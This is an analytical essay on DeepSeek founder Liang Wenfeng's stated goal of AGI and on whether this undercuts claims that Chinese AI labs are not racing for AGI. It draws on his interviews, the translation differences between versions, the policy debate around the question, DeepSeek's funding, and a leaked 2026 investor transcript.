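# Liang Wenfeng's AGI goal and the claim that Chinese labs are not racing for AGI

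## What did Liang Wenfeng say about AGI in 2023 and 2024?

Liang Wenfeng founded and runs DeepSeek, a Chinese company that develops large AI models and publishes them for anyone to download. In two interviews, in May 2023 and July 2024, he said the company's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some analysts hold that Chinese AI companies want useful products and are not racing to build AGI, and their critics cite Liang as a counterexample.

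AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) defined it as AI that "reaches or surpasses human cognitive capabilities". OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that outdo humans at most economically valuable tasks, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report of January 2025. Liang did not define the term in either interview, but in 2023 he spoke of "human-like AGI", which is closer to the first definition.

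A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can build many products on. Making one requires training a neural network on enormous amounts of text, and often images, which takes a great deal of computing power ("compute"), mostly from thousands of specialised chips. An application is a product for a particular use, such as a chatbot or a factory tool, that runs on a model. Its maker can rent or download a model that somebody else trained, so applications cost less and tend to earn money sooner. Companies also sell access to their foundation models, so working on them does not prove that a company aims at AGI, but a company that builds only applications is hardly aiming at it.

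Liang was born in 1985 and grew up in a small city in Guangdong, where his father taught primary school. He studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University. Yu (2023), who interviewed him for *The Madness of High-Flyer*, writes that he was already convinced in 2008 that AI would change the world. After graduating, he lived in a cheap rented house in Chengdu and tried to break into several fields before he succeeded in finance. High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he co-founded in 2015, trades on the output of mathematical models instead of human analysis. By 2021 it managed 100 billion yuan, which WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* puts at around $15 billion.

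The fund also bought graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models). Liang said it had 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000. High-Flyer founded an AI company in 2019 and built a supercomputer with 1,100 GPUs for about 200 million yuan. Two years later it invested 1 billion yuan in a second machine with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Yu said that number was commonly accepted as the minimum for training a large model from scratch. WIRED described these machines as tools for analysing financial data. Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few cards, and that he bought the rest out of curiosity about how far AI could go. He gave this explanation after the fact, but the scale of the purchases is consistent with it.

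### May 2023: "We're going to do AGI"

High-Flyer named its new company DeepSeek in May 2023. That month, Liang's first public interview after more than a decade in business appeared in Waves (暗涌), a business publication of the Chinese media group 36Kr. Asked whether he would train a general model or one for a single industry such as finance, he answered, in Cosmia Nebula's translation, "We're going to do AGI." He said large language models were probably a necessary step and already had some first traits of AGI, so DeepSeek would start with them and then move on to models with vision.

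Many Chinese startups were then giving up on foundation models because the big technology companies had entered the field. Liang said that DeepSeek would not turn early to applications and would do "just research and exploration", partly because he expected applications to become easier to build, so that a startup could enter that market at any point in the next twenty years.

Liang said his motive was curiosity. He conjectured that human intelligence may essentially be language, and that a person who believes he is thinking may really be weaving language in his head. If so, a system that masters language might acquire the general abilities that go with it, and human-like AGI could come from language models. When the interviewer asked what excited him most, he said it was finding out whether this conjecture was true.

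Liang said research was more expensive than replication. A company that only wants to replicate an existing model can work from public papers and code and train it in a few attempts. Research requires many experiments and comparisons, so it needs more compute and better people. High-Flyer would pay for much of this. Liang had also spoken to venture capital firms and found them wary, because they wanted to see products soon and sell their stakes at a profit.

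The interviewer then suggested that a commercial company must be crazy to enter research that takes unlimited money. Liang replied that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason if he had to. He explained that it was 划不来, roughly "it doesn't pay", because basic research returns little on what it costs (Xinmin Weekly, 2025). He compared the spending to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people who are eager to play.

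In the same interview, Liang left room for revenue, saying that DeepSeek could publish most of its results and still commercialise its work. He also wanted small developers to have cheap access to large models. His AGI goal doubled as a recruiting pitch, since he was hiring at the time and said in 2024 that the hardest problems attract the best people. But he was also looking for funders, and he had little to gain by telling them that the work made no commercial sense.

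### July 2024: "our destination is AGI"

By the second interview, people in the industry were talking about DeepSeek V2, which was released in May 2024. It cost users 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response.

The interviewer asked why DeepSeek had started with the structure of the model itself, when most Chinese companies copied the structure of Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta publishes, and went straight to applications. Liang granted that copying Llama was reasonable for anyone who wanted products quickly. "But our destination is AGI," he said, in the translation by ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, so the company had to study new structures that would get stronger capability out of limited resources. The Chinese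 text in Waves, 我们目的地是 AGI, uses the English acronym. This avoids an ambiguity, because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean merely general-purpose AI.

Liang argued that AGI requires larger models than those of 2024, and that larger models need more compute. DeepSeek could not simply buy more, because the United States had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so it had to get more capability out of each unit of compute. Llama's architecture was a poor starting point because Liang judged it to be about two generations behind the best foreign work in training efficiency and in the cost of running the model, and a copy would have the same weaknesses.

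He also put numbers on the gap between the best Chinese and the best foreign models. Suppose that the best foreign laboratory needs an amount of compute C to reach some level of ability. Weaker model structure and training dynamics (how learning proceeds during training) might double the requirement, to 2C. Chinese models might also learn half as much from the same data, and a laboratory that must train on twice the data does twice the computation, which doubles the figure again:

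2 × 2 × C = 4C

Liang's estimate implies that a Chinese laboratory would get only as far with a given amount of compute as its best foreign counterpart gets with a quarter of that amount. He qualified both factors with "might" and gave no measurements to support them. Even if DeepSeek closed the whole gap, it would only be equal per unit of compute. A rival with more chips would still be ahead, which is relevant to Liang's later complaint about chips.

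V2 is an example of such research. As a language model writes, it keeps a record of the text so far in memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses that record, and Waves reported that it uses 5 to 13 per cent as much memory as the usual method. V2 also had a "mixture of experts" design, which reduces computation by using only some parts of the network for each token. Both techniques make a model cheaper to sell and easier to scale up, so the architecture alone doesn't show what DeepSeek's goal was. Liang said that costs fell as a by-product of exploring the next generation of models, and that he then set the price slightly above cost.

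Liang returned to the goal when the interviewer asked how startups could compete with big companies after the price war. He said that DeepSeek did not much care about that and that cloud services were not its main business. "Our ultimate goal is still to achieve AGI," he said. DeepSeek could make applications if necessary, but he thought the period was one of technical innovation, and he hoped other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models. He put AGI before profit again in 2026, if the leaked transcript described in The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* is accurate.

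Asked when AGI would arrive, Liang said that it could take two, five or ten years and would in any case come within our lifetimes. Even inside the company people did not agree on a roadmap, but DeepSeek had placed bets on three directions:

- **Mathematics and code.** Liang called these a natural testing ground for AGI and likened them to the board game Go. They are closed systems in which a computer can check whether an answer is right, so a model might reach high intelligence by teaching itself.
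- **Multimodality**, meaning models that handle images and other inputs besides text. Learning by taking part in the real human world might also be necessary for AGI.
- **Natural language itself.** He did not elaborate, but the bet matches his conjecture of 2023.

The second bet qualifies that conjecture somewhat, because language alone will not produce AGI if AGI requires contact with the world beyond text. Liang said he remained open to every possibility.

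DeepSeek similarly describes itself on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as "dedicated to making AGI a reality". Its motto there is about curiosity and long-termism. ChinaTalk pointed out that the company's mission statement does not mention safety, competition or the stakes for humanity.

### What he said about rivals

When Liang discussed China and the United States in 2024, he talked mostly about China's contribution to technology. He said Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money by applying technology that others invented. They had taken Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, for granted, although generations of engineers in a Western-led community had worked to achieve it. As China grew richer, he said, it should contribute instead of free-riding. He thought the real gap in AI was between originality and imitation, rather than the year or two by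 which people often said China was behind, and that China would remain a follower until that changed.

The media scholar Wanning Sun (2025) found little in the interviews to suggest that Liang wants to be the poster child of a national project. That is fair as a description of his tone, but he also expressed a national motive. He argued that Chinese chips had failed to develop because they lacked a technical community around them, and that China needed somebody at the frontier.

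When asked whether progress was slowing, after OpenAI had held a launch without the expected GPT-5, Liang was fairly optimistic about the field. He said that OpenAI is "not a god" and could not always be in front. He also said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term, and that money had never been its difficulty, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In his view, more investment does not necessarily bring more innovation, because otherwise the big companies would already have all the innovation.

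Liang did not say in either interview that DeepSeek had to beat a particular company or country to AGI. He gave two, five or ten years as a forecast but set no deadline, and he did not discuss what would follow if somebody else got there first. He said DeepSeek had set its prices while working at its own pace. He clearly wanted to close a gap with the leaders, which is a competitive aim, but a laboratory can want that without hurrying to reach AGI before anyone else.

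### How the words reached English readers

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, translated the 2024 interview late that year, when few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek. The company became widely known in January 2025, after it released its R1 model and, as Fortune (2025) reported, technology stocks fell around the world. Reporters then looked for Liang's views and found only the two interviews. The China Academy published another English version, *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), on the day stocks fell. Nebula translated both conversations.

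The translations agree on the substance. They differ in shading, and some of the differences affect how competitive Liang sounds.

| Chinese text | Literal sense | ChinaTalk | The China Academy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 我们目的地是 AGI | Our destination is AGI | "our destination is AGI" | "our goal is AGI" |
| 我们的目标还是去实现 AGI | Our goal is still to achieve AGI | "Our ultimate goal is still to achieve AGI" | "achieving AGI is" (the main goal) |
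| 不可能一直冲在前面 | (OpenAI) cannot always be charging ahead | "won't necessarily always be at the forefront" | "can't lead forever" |
| 无法阻止被别人赶超 | (OpenAI) cannot stop others from catching up and overtaking | "can't prevent others from catching up" | "can't prevent others from catching up" |

Quotations of Liang often include the word "ultimate", which has no counterpart in the Chinese. Leaving it out doesn't weaken the statement. If anything, the word makes AGI sound further away than he did. In the last two rows, the English can be milder than the original. ChinaTalk turned a flat prediction that OpenAI would lose its lead into a possibility, and both versions left out the overtaking in 赶超, a verb that covers both catching up and overtaking. Sun instead made the claim stronger by writing that Liang's ultimate goal was to become a leader in AGI, whereas the sentence in Waves mentions only achieving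 it.

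## Who says Chinese labs are not racing for AGI, and how was Liang cited in reply?

The debate over whether China is racing for AGI is largely about American policy. If China is racing and close behind, a law that slows American companies could let an authoritarian government reach AGI first. Otherwise, a main argument for American haste is much weaker, and the United States has more room to regulate AI and cooperate with China on its risks.

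The argument for haste also assumes that coming second would be disastrous. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe the reasoning behind this belief. Once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, each generation would speed up work on the next, so even a small lead would widen. The leader could then use its better systems to develop weapons that no rival could counter.

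American companies have emphasized the threat from China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has also argued that copyright rules would damage American chances in the race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026), opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The article also reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money because China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

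Evidence that China is not racing for AGI would weaken these arguments, but it wouldn't settle the policy debate. Several of Donald Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near but still speak of a race, meaning a contest over whose chips and software the world uses. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the idea that China would press on if America slowed down "complete BS". His prediction could be right even if some Chinese labs are racing now.

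### From "There is no race" to "less discussed"

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the project that built the atomic bomb. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The commission's report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages that recommend an American race. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and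 the Americans had dozens. Lovely wrote that he was not asserting that China was "definitively NOT rushing to build AGI", and he asked why the commission had left out the evidence if it had any.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern was less careful in a comment on Lovely's article. "There is no race," he wrote, summarising a podcast by Steve Hsu, a physicist who had just spent three weeks in China. According to Gwern's summary, nobody in China wanted to spend a billion dollars on training a single model without explicit backing from the very top, and the Chinese were confident that they could catch up within a few years if anything important happened. They would let the Americans pay for the discovery, then copy it and sell it more cheaply. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern added that the United States could easily win a race "when only one side is racing", but that its victory might frighten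 China into starting its own programme. Americans would then, he argued, have a lead of a year or two and no plan for using it.

Hsu's own account was different. Larks (2024) reposted the comment on another forum in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, and a user called 1a3orn objected that Gwern had given a "somewhat lossy reflection" of the podcast. In the episode, Manifold's *Letter from Shanghai*, Hsu had described national plans to build data centres, make their chips and supply their power. He had also reported confidence that China would not "fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability). Hsu then posted his own correction, saying that government and industry do plan together "to stay at the frontier in AI/AGI/ASI", although he thought that believers in an imminent AI revolution were rarer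 in China and absent from the top government posts.

Hsu's correction rebuts the idea that China was indifferent, but it doesn't show that China was racing, because a country can stay near the frontier and be content to arrive second. His contacts expected to lag in chipmaking for some years and were "not really worried". His evidence is also hard to check because it comes from private conversations that he said he could not describe in detail. Neither Lovely nor Gwern mentioned Liang, whose second interview had appeared four months earlier.

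In September 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made the case at more length in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. They also wrote that China's leadership had not made AGI a national priority and might not even want it. They said there was a race, but that "it is being run between U.S. companies".

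Nearly all of their evidence concerns the Chinese government and its advisers. They mention DeepSeek's V3 model only as one of the successes after which Beijing pushed harder for AI use across the economy, and they don't discuss what DeepSeek's founder wants. Their conclusion about companies therefore goes further than their evidence, since a Chinese company could join the race without an order from Beijing.

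In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan grants that Chinese companies are rushing to build world-class foundation models. But he writes that AGI as "some abstract turning point in human history is less discussed" among them, and he names Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. He says Chinese developers compete to make models efficient, to get people to adopt them, and to build AI into physical products such as cars and robots. He attributes this partly to a shortage of chips and money and partly to government policy.

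In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* put the claim more cautiously. It said that China is not "obviously talking or behaving", at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that American talk of a race might push it into one. The paper cites Lovely and Ó hÉigeartaigh, while the Transformer article quotes Chan and grew out of a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh. Because these sources overlap, they provide less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests.

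### Four readings of the claim

These authors do not all deny the same thing. "China is not racing for AGI" can mean any of the following:

- No Chinese lab aims at AGI.
- Most Chinese labs do not aim at AGI.
- The Chinese state does not aim at AGI.
- Nobody in China is hurrying to get to AGI first.

If Liang meant what he said, his statement refutes the claim that no Chinese lab aims at AGI, but hardly anyone defends that claim. A forum user called Eva_B came close by saying that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with the United States on AGI. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists that remark among failed predictions.

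Liang is only one example, and not a random one, since people quote him because he stated his AGI goal so plainly. Determining whether most Chinese labs aim at AGI would require a count of labs, which depends on what counts as aiming at AGI. Chan, for example, treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in his Brookings commentary, but in *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) writes that many of China's top private-sector AI leaders talk openly about pursuing AGI, "and quite frequently". Both statements can be true if these leaders name AGI as a goal without regarding it as a turning point in history.

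Liang's statement has no bearing on whether the Chinese state aims at AGI, because he was speaking for a private company and said nothing about what officials wanted. Most of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence is about the state, so they can be right about Beijing even if Liang is sincere.

The claim that nobody in China is racing to reach AGI first would be false if even one Chinese lab were. Liang's words don't show that DeepSeek is such a lab, because he set no deadline and named no rival he had to beat. A person can pursue AGI out of curiosity and at his own pace, and can even expect to get there second. Evidence of a race would have to come from how fast DeepSeek works and what it commits to the goal.

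### Who has quoted Liang, and for what purpose

The most direct use of Liang's words in reply to the sceptics is in *Is China racing to AGI?*, a staged debate that ChinaTalk published in April 2025. An invented "Believer" insists that China is racing to beat the United States, and a "Skeptic" doubts it. After a long exchange about government policy, the Believer says the labs are "charging ahead — policymakers or not!" As evidence, the Believer first quotes Liang's sentence "Our destination is AGI", then similar statements from the heads or founders of three other Chinese startups.

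The Skeptic accepts that some startups are ambitious, but replies that other Chinese executives are less enthusiastic and that the startup 01.AI has backed away from foundation models. The Skeptic also argues that Liang might struggle to raise the money his ambition requires, since Liang himself had complained that Chinese investors want quick returns.

The reply about money is weak in DeepSeek's case. By 2024 Liang was saying that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The Skeptic admits that DeepSeek is "a bit of a special case" because its parent, High-Flyer, pays for everything. Later in the debate, the Skeptic argues that China lacks belief in AGI more than it lacks chips, since its chips are spread across many small clusters. Liang's complaint about chips is evidence against this, at least for DeepSeek, but the Believer never uses it.

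The Believer also points out that Liang met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping after DeepSeek became famous. The Skeptic answers that the government's plans afterwards still focused on applications. If Liang had hoped to win Li over to AGI, he seems to have left "empty-handed".

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, "especially when it comes to China's government policy". It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. But it also said that its own question "assumes a monolith where none exists". Founders such as Liang "dream of AGI while policymakers prioritize practical wins". ChinaTalk thus accepted that Liang is pursuing AGI, but not that his goal shows what China as a whole is doing. It limited the debate to China's intentions, not its chances of success, and warned that the arguments reflected the situation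 in early 2025.

Part of the debate is about belief in AGI, as distinct from aiming or racing for it. ChinaTalk calls people "AGI-pilled" if they think that AI that can surpass humans in essentially all cognitive domains will probably arrive within years rather than decades, and that this justifies large-scale investment. Liang comes close to this description. He forecast AGI in two, five or ten years, but his fallback claim that it would come within our lifetimes could also mean decades.

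Chan also quotes the sentence in a February 2026 essay in his newsletter, High Capacity. He agrees with the sceptics that Beijing is not in an all-out rush to AGI, and he cites Liang and other executives to show how far their ambitions differ from the government's priorities. He calls the difference a puzzle. One of his explanations, which resembles Gwern's fast follower, is that many people in China seem to think that if the United States reaches AGI first, China can quickly catch up and even overtake it. If Chinese labs share that view, they can aim for AGI without feeling they must be first. In April 2026 Chan again contrasted companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba with Chinese policymakers in testimony to a congressional committee, which Brookings also published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

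The Transformer article similarly concedes that the chief executives of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the startup Zhipu have voiced ambitions to build AGI, but argues that their investment is a fraction of what Western labs spend. Spending is relevant because racing takes resources as well as intent. But low spending is ambiguous evidence about motive, because a lab that can't get more chips may still be moving as fast as it can.

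Other writers cite Liang for different purposes. Sun reported Liang's AGI goal in a profile but did not connect it to the dispute about racing. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Allen supported export controls and quoted Liang's complaint about chips. Allen added that, according to Liang, the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result. But in the 2024 Waves interview, Liang attributed those multiples to weaker model design and less efficient use of data.

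William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University, disagree with the sceptics for reasons unrelated to Liang. They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the Chinese and English terms for AGI used interchangeably. "Both sides are talking the same endgame," they said. Their claim that the goal is shared does not address how fast either side is moving.

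### The argument from what DeepSeek built

The LessWrong post that lists Eva_B's remark also criticised the sceptics, but its author argued from the quality of Chinese models and never quoted Liang. DeepSeek and others had openly released models that the author considered equal to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The author concluded that people worried about AI risk had underestimated both China's ability and the priority it gave to AI, and accused them of refusing to admit it.

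One of those people, the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, had said about two years earlier that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. He replied that only American actors had been stoking the race at the time, and that others had since joined it. Lovely, whose article was also on the list, denied making a bad prediction, saying he had only asked for evidence. He thought DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models were impressive but had not advanced the limits of what AI could do, except perhaps at a given cost. He conceded that part of Gwern's comment had held up less well, and that DeepSeek had made the Chinese Communist Party more interested in AGI.

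Lovely still did not accept that "China" was racing. By the same standard, he wrote, the United States wasn't racing either, though some American companies were, with varying support from their government. When the post's author asked what would change his mind, he proposed counting a state as racing if it takes a dramatic step, such as consolidating large amounts of compute in projects it owns or contracts. His example came from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which one state-backed group uses almost half of China's AI compute and over 80 per cent of new chips go to a single site. He invited the author to suggest other thresholds.

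The author rejected the test, replying that a race does not need "a dramatic centralized investment" and that the Chinese "have caught up" whatever Lovely's definition. But catching up does not show that a lab intends to race for AGI. A lab can catch up by following closely, as Gwern had predicted, and it can build excellent models because they are useful. Another participant made the same point by asking for evidence that Chinese labs or the Party were trying to build AGI and not just useful AI. The author again cited the quality and openness of the models, though Liang's interviews would have been better evidence, at least for his own lab.

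But the author was right that the test misses something, because it can detect only a race run by a state. Lovely himself believed that American companies were racing without state direction. A Chinese company could do the same while Beijing left the country's compute scattered and never mentioned AGI.

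## Do DeepSeek's actions match the stated goal, and is it racing?

A founder gives up nothing by saying he is building AGI. Saying so attracts researchers, as Liang acknowledged in 2024, and can attract investors. His words are more believable where DeepSeek gave up money or customers to act on them.

High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, before ChatGPT made large language models popular and before Liang founded DeepSeek, so the purchase can't have been meant to impress DeepSeek recruits. But the only evidence that Liang was motivated by curiosity about AI is his own later account.

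DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. At first Liang had little choice, since the venture capital firms he spoke to in 2023 were wary. Investors would surely have been keener after R1 made the company famous in January 2025, yet DeepSeek waited another seventeen months to raise money.

R1 also brought DeepSeek's chatbot many new users. According to the leaked transcript of Liang's 2026 meeting with investors, he did not try to keep these users or make money from them, although he thought that spending heavily to compete with ByteDance for users could have worked. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's analysis of the transcript, notes that the lab even considered closing its consumer products. Neglecting such a popular product suggests that DeepSeek did not want a consumer business.

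DeepSeek's published research and open weights are weaker evidence than they look, because by Liang's account they cost the company very little. DeepSeek sells access to its models through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use them. It sets the price so that a batch of servers pays for itself in about ten months. In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the transcript, Liang gives Nvidia chips a working life of five years. Over that time a server would bring in six times its price:

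60 months ÷ 10 months = 6

This is presumably what he meant when he told investors that DeepSeek earns "six times". Other companies can download the same model and sell access to it, but he said their costs are too high to profit at DeepSeek's price. Releasing models openly would hurt only a company that wanted to earn a hundred times its costs.

These choices make it unlikely that Liang is after quick profits, though they don't rule out that he wants large profits later. He compared the consumer and business markets of 2025 and 2026 to sesame seeds and said the watermelons were still to come, and he had no doubt that AGI would be worth a great deal of money. But even if he hopes to profit from AGI, DeepSeek is still aiming for it if that goal guides its research.

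### The first outside money

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion), according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. Liang himself contributed about 20 billion yuan, or 40 per cent of the new money. At that valuation, the other investors' 30 billion yuan bought only about 7.5 per cent of DeepSeek.

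In *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, Dina (2026) described Liang's contribution as a controlling share and named Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the top backers. Many outside investors, including Tencent, NetEase, JD.com and several listed companies, hold their stake through a Hangzhou partnership rather than in their own names, as 林 (2026) reported in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. Limited partners usually leave decisions to the partnership's manager, so they tend to have less say than ordinary shareholders.

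ChinaTalk found it hard to doubt Liang's conviction when he had put so much of his own wealth into DeepSeek. But he was also investing in a company whose valuation was rising. By July, DeepSeek was seeking more money at a valuation of 480 billion yuan, a fifth higher than in June. His 20 billion yuan investment is good evidence that he wanted to keep control of the company, but weaker evidence of his reasons for wanting it.

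### The 2026 transcript and its reliability

Liang spoke to investors online on 20 May 2026, while the first round was still open. On the night of 22 July, a 42-page PDF that purported to be a transcript of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet. According to its notes, software transcribed a 3-hour-44-minute recording, and an AI system then edited the text without marking the speakers. In *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, 姚 (2026) searched for the recording and found no public copy. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) reproduced the text with a warning that names, numbers and wording might be wrong.

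DeepSeek has not confirmed the document, according to Feng (2026) in the South China Morning Post. But an institutional investor in DeepSeek told National Business Daily that the contents were genuine, according to 李 and 温 (2026) in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. Earlier reporting supports the document's main points. 姚 cites a Bloomberg Law report of 22 May in which unnamed sources said that Liang had told investors he was still committed to AGI and open source. In June, one of Jiang's sources said that Liang had stressed AGI repeatedly at an online meeting in May and was interested only in what would make models more intelligent.

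The gist is therefore well supported, but individual words and figures are not. For example, Liang compared DeepSeek's openness with that of Zhipu, another Chinese AI company. In 虎嗅网's text he says Zhipu seems "forced" (被迫) to publish its models, but in 凤凰网科技's he says it seems "chased" (被追).

The English text published by 36Kr also overstates the funding sums tenfold and garbles a remark about open source. The funding error probably comes from the Chinese unit 亿, which means 100 million, so 500亿 is 50 billion, not 500 billion.

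Liang was asking for money when he made these remarks, so the objection that such statements are easy to make applies to them too. DeepSeek was famous by then, which it had not been in 2023, and investors may have found a founder who cared only about AGI more attractive than one who promised revenue. His statements to them about his research plans are more useful, because they can be compared with what DeepSeek works on.

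### The roadmap

Liang described progress in AI as a staircase on which each step depends on the one before. Language models are the base, and he expects the following steps:

1. Chain of thought was the step of 2025. A model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which lets it solve harder problems.
2. Agents are the step of 2026. An agent carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program, instead of answering a single question.
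3. Continual learning comes next. Today's models do not go on learning from their work as an employee does, so users have to supply all the context for each task. Liang said nobody in the world had found a method that works, and when an investor asked for a timeline he gave none.
4. Models then help build their successors. Once a model can keep learning, he expects it to do almost everything people can do, including AI research. He called this point a singularity but said it would be a long, gradual change.
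5. Embodied AI, meaning robots that can do housework or care for old people, comes last.

Liang has come closest to defining AGI in the fourth step, and his description is similar to the usual definition. He put robots last because he expects AI systems that do AI research to make them much easier to build. He said that starting with robots would be hard manual work, whereas DeepSeek could follow its own roadmap without overtime.

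In 2024, Liang counted models that handle images among his three bets and thought AGI might need to learn by taking part in the real world. But in elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 remarks from his investor meeting, he calls multimodality a component that matters to products and not part of the main line. He would hardly need to make such revisions if the goal only served recruitment.

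Liang also used the roadmap to decide what DeepSeek would not do. He said video generation was a good business but had nothing to do with the upper limit of intelligence, so DeepSeek would not pursue it. He ruled out 3D generation and world models (systems that learn to simulate their surroundings) for the same reason. He treated hallucination, models' tendency to state falsehoods confidently, as a product problem that was not a priority.

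DeepSeek turned down video, a good business, because it lies off the path to AGI, as you would expect of a lab that aims at AGI. A small company short of chips also has ordinary reasons to avoid video, and Liang observed that small companies had entered the field and later dropped out. But limited resources do not explain why he would put continual learning, which has no known solution and no product, ahead of fixing errors that annoy paying customers.

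### Is DeepSeek in a hurry?

Whether DeepSeek is racing for AGI, rather than just aiming for it, depends on how fast it is moving and how many resources it is committing. The transcript contains evidence on both sides.

Liang wanted to buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price, ideally spending the new money within half a year, because he thought Nvidia chips were better than cash in the bank. He believes in scaling, the idea that larger models trained with more data and compute perform better, and he said that only a lack of compute had kept DeepSeek's models at their present size. He told the investors that people in Silicon Valley who said scaling was reaching its limit were talking about Silicon Valley, and that China had never got that far.

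In English excerpts published by The Low Down, a newsletter of the consultancy Momentum Works, Liang also says that each new model should first of all help DeepSeek build the next one faster, which he calls "the fastest route to AGI". He expected progress to become non-linear as a result.

Americans who argue for moving fast start from the same premise and conclude that a small lead would widen until nobody could catch the leader. Liang did not draw that conclusion. He expected many winners, which gave him less reason to fear coming second. He thought rival models would differ mainly in cost, timing and user experience, and that three or four companies would remain in real competition in China. He said the AI era might produce many trillion-scale companies and that he would be very happy if DeepSeek were one of them.

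Liang wanted to cut the gap with the United States to six or even three months while using a fraction of the compute, and perhaps to overtake American labs in some areas. This target is modest in one respect, since a lab three months behind is still not first. How ambitious it is depends on the present gap, for which the transcript gives inconsistent figures. In a single passage, Liang puts DeepSeek 12 months behind, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and finally sums this up as two years behind with a twentieth of the compute. Cutting the gap to three months would take an enormous effort if it is now two years, but not if it is six months.

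Much of what he said about the company sounds unhurried. He called restraint a strategy, saying that DeepSeek gives up users, profit and exclusive control of its models because this makes it more likely to achieve AGI. Staff seldom work overtime. They are supposed to spend no more than half their time on formal projects and can spend the rest on whatever research they like. ChinaTalk concluded that Liang "doesn't sound like he is racing against time", but pointed out that a follower has reason to hope the race is far from over. It also noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours.

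Short hours are ambiguous evidence about whether DeepSeek is racing, though. Liang explained that people under pressure do poor research and that a company with few projects has less to do. If he is right about pressure, a relaxed lab might reach AGI sooner than an exhausted one. He was also willing to give his best people dull work when he thought it urgent. He said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling training data and that the company could afford to expand this work as fast as possible.

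Open weights are harder to reconcile with racing, because a lab trying to reach AGI first would not normally help its competitors. Liang said DeepSeek's strongest models would probably be open too, and that he hoped competitors would manage to run them.

### Does the chip shortage hide a race?

DeepSeek may look calm only because it can't get more chips. According to Liang, in May 2026 it had compute equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He estimated that the world's largest model used about 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with a few tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. He said training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting experiments.

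Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, 8 per cent of that number. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than he did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably ones that American export rules keep out of China.

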